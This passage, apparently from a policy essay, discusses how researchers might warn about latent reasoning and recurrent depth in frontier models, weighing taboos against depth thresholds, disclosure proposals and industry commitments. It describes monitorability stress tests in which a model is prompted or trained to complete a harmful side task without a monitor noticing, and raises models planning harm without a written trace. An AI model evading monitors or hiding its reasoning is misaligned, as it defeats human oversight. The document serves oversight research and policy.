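| Draw a line that companies should not cross | A lot, because a rule has to say what it forbids | Likely to cost the most, especially among people who build looped models | Room for harmless exceptions |
| Ask for measurement and disclosure | Moderate, though the figures may interest rivals | Costs little if the measure is sound | Any immediate limit |

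### Speaking privately, or without naming a method

A safety researcher who is worried about a design can write to the company instead of posting about it. Hardly anyone else then hears of the method, and if the researcher has misunderstood it, an engineer can correct the mistake before it becomes public. This works much better at companies where safety researchers have friends and former colleagues than where they know nobody.

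A private request is also easy to ignore. Szilard's letter to Joliot failed partly because nobody else seemed to be backing it. OpenAI employed several of the people who wrote the 2025 position paper, but outsiders learned how deep Astra's computation was only after people complained in public. Other experts also can't check a concern raised in private. If the researcher mentions a competitor's design, the message can still make the recipient fear its rivals, and nobody else is in a position to correct it.

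People who find security flaws in software often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed period, which gives the maker a reason to respond. Safety researchers could similarly send a draft of their warning to an engineer who builds latent reasoning models, then publish the corrected version. That should catch most technical errors without giving up public pressure.

A public warning can also focus on what safety researchers want to keep, as the Frontier Model Forum's brief on chain-of-thought monitoring does. The Forum asks developers to publish monitorability tests and to avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that, all else equal, they prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The brief mentions latent reasoning as a class but doesn't recommend against any particular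 system, so an engineer would learn almost nothing from it about how to build one. The Forum also asks companies to consider monitorability when they choose data and algorithms, which a campaign against one architecture would not cover.

The drawback is that a company can do nearly anything and still claim to have followed the advice. All else is rarely equal when a new design saves money, and the brief says other considerations may override its recommendations. Its example is refusing a change that would slightly improve a model but make the model's reasoning much less legible. The brief gives no guidance to a company that expects a large improvement for a moderate loss of legibility.

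Test scores make this approach more precise. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three groups. In the first, researchers change some prompts, and a monitor has to tell from the chain of thought which ones they changed. In the second, the monitor has to work out which steps led to the answer, and in the third, it has to predict some property of the response. OpenAI found that models with longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. A critic can point to a fall in such scores without mentioning architecture. But the tests need a trained model, so they come after the company has spent most of the money, and there is no agreement on what score is too low.

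### An honest forecast or a campaign?

The forum post *Features that current AIs don’t have that future AIs will have* lists neuralese, along with models that update their own weights while in use and models that send internal vectors directly to one another. Its title makes neuralese sound certain. One commenter objected to presenting it as "some immutable inevitable event", thought it reasonable for AI companies to coordinate on banning it, and suggested other titles, such as "Features of future AIs that we could collectively decide to avoid".

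Another respondent asked whether the same objection applied to supply and demand. If it did, someone who predicted after a bad harvest that bread would cost more would have to say instead that the government should consider fixing prices, or that the mills should coordinate to put more sawdust in the flour. On this view, a forecaster's job is to say what will happen, and bending the forecast to serve a campaign makes it worthless.

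The commenter replied that farmers do good by selling to the highest bidder, because high prices attract imports, whereas employees who refuse to work on neuralese make human extinction less likely. That doesn't answer the objection, since a forecast can be accurate whether or not the outcome is good. The commenter's second reply was better: predicting that companies will adopt neuralese also means predicting that their employees will fail to coordinate against it, and the commenter didn't want to announce that while "pretty unsure" and without any argument for it.

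The post doesn't argue for its confident title either. It says only that English is plausibly not the most efficient way to structure thoughts. People who care about honest forecasting and people campaigning against neuralese should both want a more cautious title.

The comparison with bread is also flawed, because one person's prediction hardly affects the thousands of farmers and bakers who set the price. Only a handful of companies will decide whether frontier models use latent reasoning, and some of their employees read these forums, so a prediction might influence the outcome. A forecaster can allow for this without biasing the forecast, by giving a probability and saying what it depends on. For example, they might write that there is a 70% chance of a frontier model like Coconut by 2030, but only 30% if the leading companies agree on a limit (both numbers are invented). An engineer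 who opposes the method would then see that resistance could matter. If the forecaster thinks an agreement would make no difference, they should say so, even though it may discourage people.

A pessimist in the same discussion predicted in some detail how adoption would happen. Companies would build models that translate neuralese into something people can understand. They would admit that the translation isn't fully reliable, then point out that an ordinary chain of thought isn't either. This forecast is more useful than a bare statement that neuralese is coming, because it gives opponents of latent reasoning a specific argument to prepare for.

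### Where to draw a line

If companies have a choice, a warning should specify what to refuse. Linch compares two rules. A categorical taboo would forbid any recurrence that doesn't pass through language, however small. A threshold would limit the number of serial steps a model can take before it produces language.

Linch thinks most technical experts prefer the threshold, because depth is what matters for monitoring. A 128-layer model that loops eight times runs 128 × 8 = 1,024 layers between tokens. It needn't be any harder to monitor than a 1,024-layer model that runs once, but a taboo on recurrence would forbid only the looping model.

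Linch nonetheless moderately prefers the taboo because it is simpler and easier to enforce. People haven't agreed on a number for the threshold, and frontier developers don't publish how many layers their models have, so a company can always say it is below the limit. Linch also doubts that adding ordinary layers is a practical way to reach extreme depth, which makes loops more important to restrict.

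Linch illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise the line "no nuclear weapons", even though the smallest nuclear bombs are less powerful than the largest conventional ones and a taboo based on explosive yield might seem more logical. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that once countries accept small nuclear weapons in war, there is no obvious place to stop. Similarly, a company that has accepted two loops has no obvious reason to refuse four.

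Linch's other example is the ban on doping in sport, which is also categorical. Laboratory tests make errors, and some banned substances occur naturally in the body, so the authorities use numerical limits to enforce the ban. People understand that the limits stand in for the real rule. The cyclist Lance Armstrong's boast that he had never failed a test didn't show he was clean, and investigators eventually caught him through his teammates' testimony. Linch accepts that a law on latent reasoning might need a numerical limit too, but thinks the public should still feel free to criticise a company that stays under the limit while breaking the spirit of the rule.

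The nuclear comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, while the public learned about Astra's loops from a leak. A categorical rule does help insiders, because an employee or auditor can say whether a model loops much more easily than they can certify its depth.

A taboo on recurrence and a limit on depth both produce odd results for some models. Redwood Research notes that the open model Kimi-K3 uses components called Gated DeltaNets, which pass an internal state from token to token. This gives it more depth per layer than a standard transformer, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning. A strict taboo on recurrence would arguably forbid Kimi-K3, which people already use. A depth limit has trouble with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose depth score is high because of long chains of very small calculations. Redwood regards that score as a flaw in its own definition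 of depth.

A threshold could still separate the most worrying designs from ordinary ones. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had a depth of more than about 34,000 operations, twice that of the deepest open model that reasons in text. If a rule set the limit there, which Redwood has not proposed, the 32-layer model used as an example earlier could loop 12 times (31,488) but not 13 (34,112), since each pass has a depth of 2,624. A hundred Coconut-style latent steps would have a depth of 262,400, nearly eight times the limit. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie, with two loops each, would probably be well within it.

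A threshold of 34,000 operations should damage credibility less than a taboo among people who build small looped models, because it wouldn't apply to most of them. A taboo implies that all their work is illegitimate, unless it applies only to frontier developers. But a taboo is much easier to explain to a journalist or a legislator, and the threshold is unlikely to rally support.

The best compromise may be to require any frontier developer that adds recurrence to report and explain it, even if the serial depth is small, and to use the depth to decide what the developer may build. Redwood suggests something close to this in a footnote to its newer proposal, which says that a qualitatively new way of increasing serial depth could be a reason to require a fresh assessment.

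### Asking for a number

That proposal, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), came out nine days after the leak about Astra. In it, Redwood asks companies to disclose enough for outsiders to see how they are trading monitorability for performance, but doesn't ask them to stop using recurrence.

First, companies would work with outside evaluators to publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models. Redwood counts a general-purpose model as near-frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, even if it is a prototype used only inside the company. The evaluators could interview staff instead of inspecting the designs, provided that employees could also report false statements to them.

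Second, companies would regularly share evidence of how well overseers can monitor these models, and outside experts would review it and run their own experiments. In one kind of stress test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, which it tries to complete without a monitor noticing. They first simply tell the model to avoid being caught, then improve the prompt, then train the model to evade the monitor. A model is more monitorable if the monitor stops it more often.

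Third, each company would state in a published policy which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it and how it weighs monitorability against performance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a calculator that estimates the main measure, a model's depth, within seconds, though it overestimates. For the largest Gemma 3 model, it gives 14,856 operations, while the researchers got 11,662 by working through the design by hand. A company could therefore appear to cut a model's depth by a fifth just by switching from the calculator to a hand calculation. Redwood asks companies to publish their method and apply the same one to open models.

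Redwood also suggests stating a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. If a company said that its model was three times as deep as the largest Gemma 3, anyone could calculate that its depth was about 35,000 operations. Outsiders could not do this with Pachocki's comparison, because GPT-4 is not an open model.

This approach should do little harm to a safety researcher's standing with engineers, because it asks for a figure they can calculate and dispute. A limit based on depth would also leave developers other ways to improve their models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of only 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters that uses about 11 billion of them for each token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3's 12-billion-parameter version. (The larger model was handling much shorter texts, which accounts for a small part of the gap.)

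Disclosure might still encourage rivals. Redwood wants companies to reveal roughly what share of their research computing power and staff goes to riskier architectures. If a competitor read that OpenAI had put a tenth of its researchers on latent reasoning, it might well do the same. Redwood acknowledges that its proposal would expose some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it. A safer version would give the investment figures to the outside evaluator and publish only the depth. Accurate figures would also help with the confused reporting Pachocki complained about, since a company has less reason to panic if it knows its rival has merely doubled its depth.

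Redwood warns that depth figures may barely change when AI agents start exchanging internal states instead of text, so it asks companies to disclose these exchanges separately.

Kahn reports that Kokotajlo wanted the industry standard he proposed to Pachocki to stop monitorability from declining further or, better, to start a "race to the top". That would happen only if customers, regulators or employees rewarded the companies that score well, which they can't do until the scores are public and comparable.

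### What companies had agreed by December 2026

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the closest thing to a reporting duty. It is part of the code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The report that a company sends the EU's AI Office on each model must include a high-level description of the architecture and say how the model differs from the company's others. It must also cover anything that materially changes the risks. The code's examples include new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans". If the press reports about Astra are right, its recurrent depth is the kind of change these examples describe.

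But the code sets no limit on depth or legibility, and it lets companies send the report through a secure channel, so the public may never learn what OpenAI wrote about Astra. The report can also arrive long after the company has chosen an architecture. Redwood wants its reporting to cover internal prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage.

The code also shows that a rule can cover latent reasoning without advertising it. Its drafters finished when OpenAI's o3 was among the most advanced models, and they covered the issue in two plainly worded list items that don't use the word "neuralese".

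In the United States, companies have made only voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

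It had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments mentions the chain of thought or model architecture, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

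Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) explains in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the talks began before the September alarm and grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. Pachocki suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the mandatory standards he wants, but he doesn't propose a limit on depth.

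In early December 2026, no public agreement between companies limited latent reasoning or required them to publish how much of it their models could do. But the companies were about to choose auditors and write standards, so safety researchers can ask for something specific and fairly small.

### One warning, rewritten

This invented post combines several features of the September reactions:

> OpenAI's Astra thinks in neuralese, so nobody can read its thoughts any more. The technique is incredibly powerful and every other lab will copy it. OpenAI has crossed a red line. All research on recurrent models has to stop before one of them gets us killed.

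In December 2026 the same writer could have posted this instead:

> OpenAI's own tests show that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more work before it writes anything down. OpenAI says the extra depth is modest, and outsiders don't know whether it made the reasoning harder to monitor. With far more depth, a model might plan something harmful without leaving any written trace, and that frightens me. Companies can still decide not to build that model. The outside auditor OpenAI has promised to hire should check how much its best models, released or not, can do between readable steps. OpenAI should publish the result as a multiple of an open model's result, along with the limit it won't exceed.

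The original's first sentence is false, because Astra still writes a chain of thought. The new first sentence relies on OpenAI's system card, which reports decreases on its standard monitorability tests, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. Specialists such as Raschka objected to exaggerated technical claims about Astra, so accuracy should protect the writer's credibility with them, though this is a judgement that the climate experiments didn't test.

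The revised warning drops "neuralese" because readers disagree about whether the term covers a small amount of looping. It also drops "incredibly powerful" because the phrase might persuade a developer who doubts that the method works. Bostrom's theory and cases such as Zawahiri's letter support that second change, though the letter involved a very different audience. The warning still advertises the method somewhat, since the writer can't explain the danger without saying that recurrent depth lets a model do more work.

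The new version replaces the prediction that every lab will copy OpenAI with a statement that companies have a choice. No study shows that this change affects what developers do. A writer who does expect the others to follow should give a probability instead of hiding the forecast. The new version also replaces the red line, because OpenAI never agreed to one, with a request that the company set and publish a limit.

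The best-supported change is to request an audit instead of demanding that all research stop. An audit is closer to the hand-washing signs than to the compulsory flu shots in the experiment by Beall and colleagues, though their participants were all members of the public.

The writer still admits being frightened, because the experiment by van Eck and van der Meer gives little reason to think a flat tone would help. But instead of Astra, the writer now fears a much deeper model that nobody is known to have built.

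The new version also puts each qualification next to the claim it limits. As Greenblatt found, a writer can't control what others quote, but it helps if each sentence is still accurate when quoted alone.

The rewrite is more than twice as long and much less exciting, so fewer people would probably share it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have written it on 1 September, because the test results, the depth figure and the promise of an auditor all came later. A careful writer that day could have said "if the report is true" and asked OpenAI how deep the model was. Pachocki might have given the same answer, or he might have replied within hours only because the first reactions were so loud.
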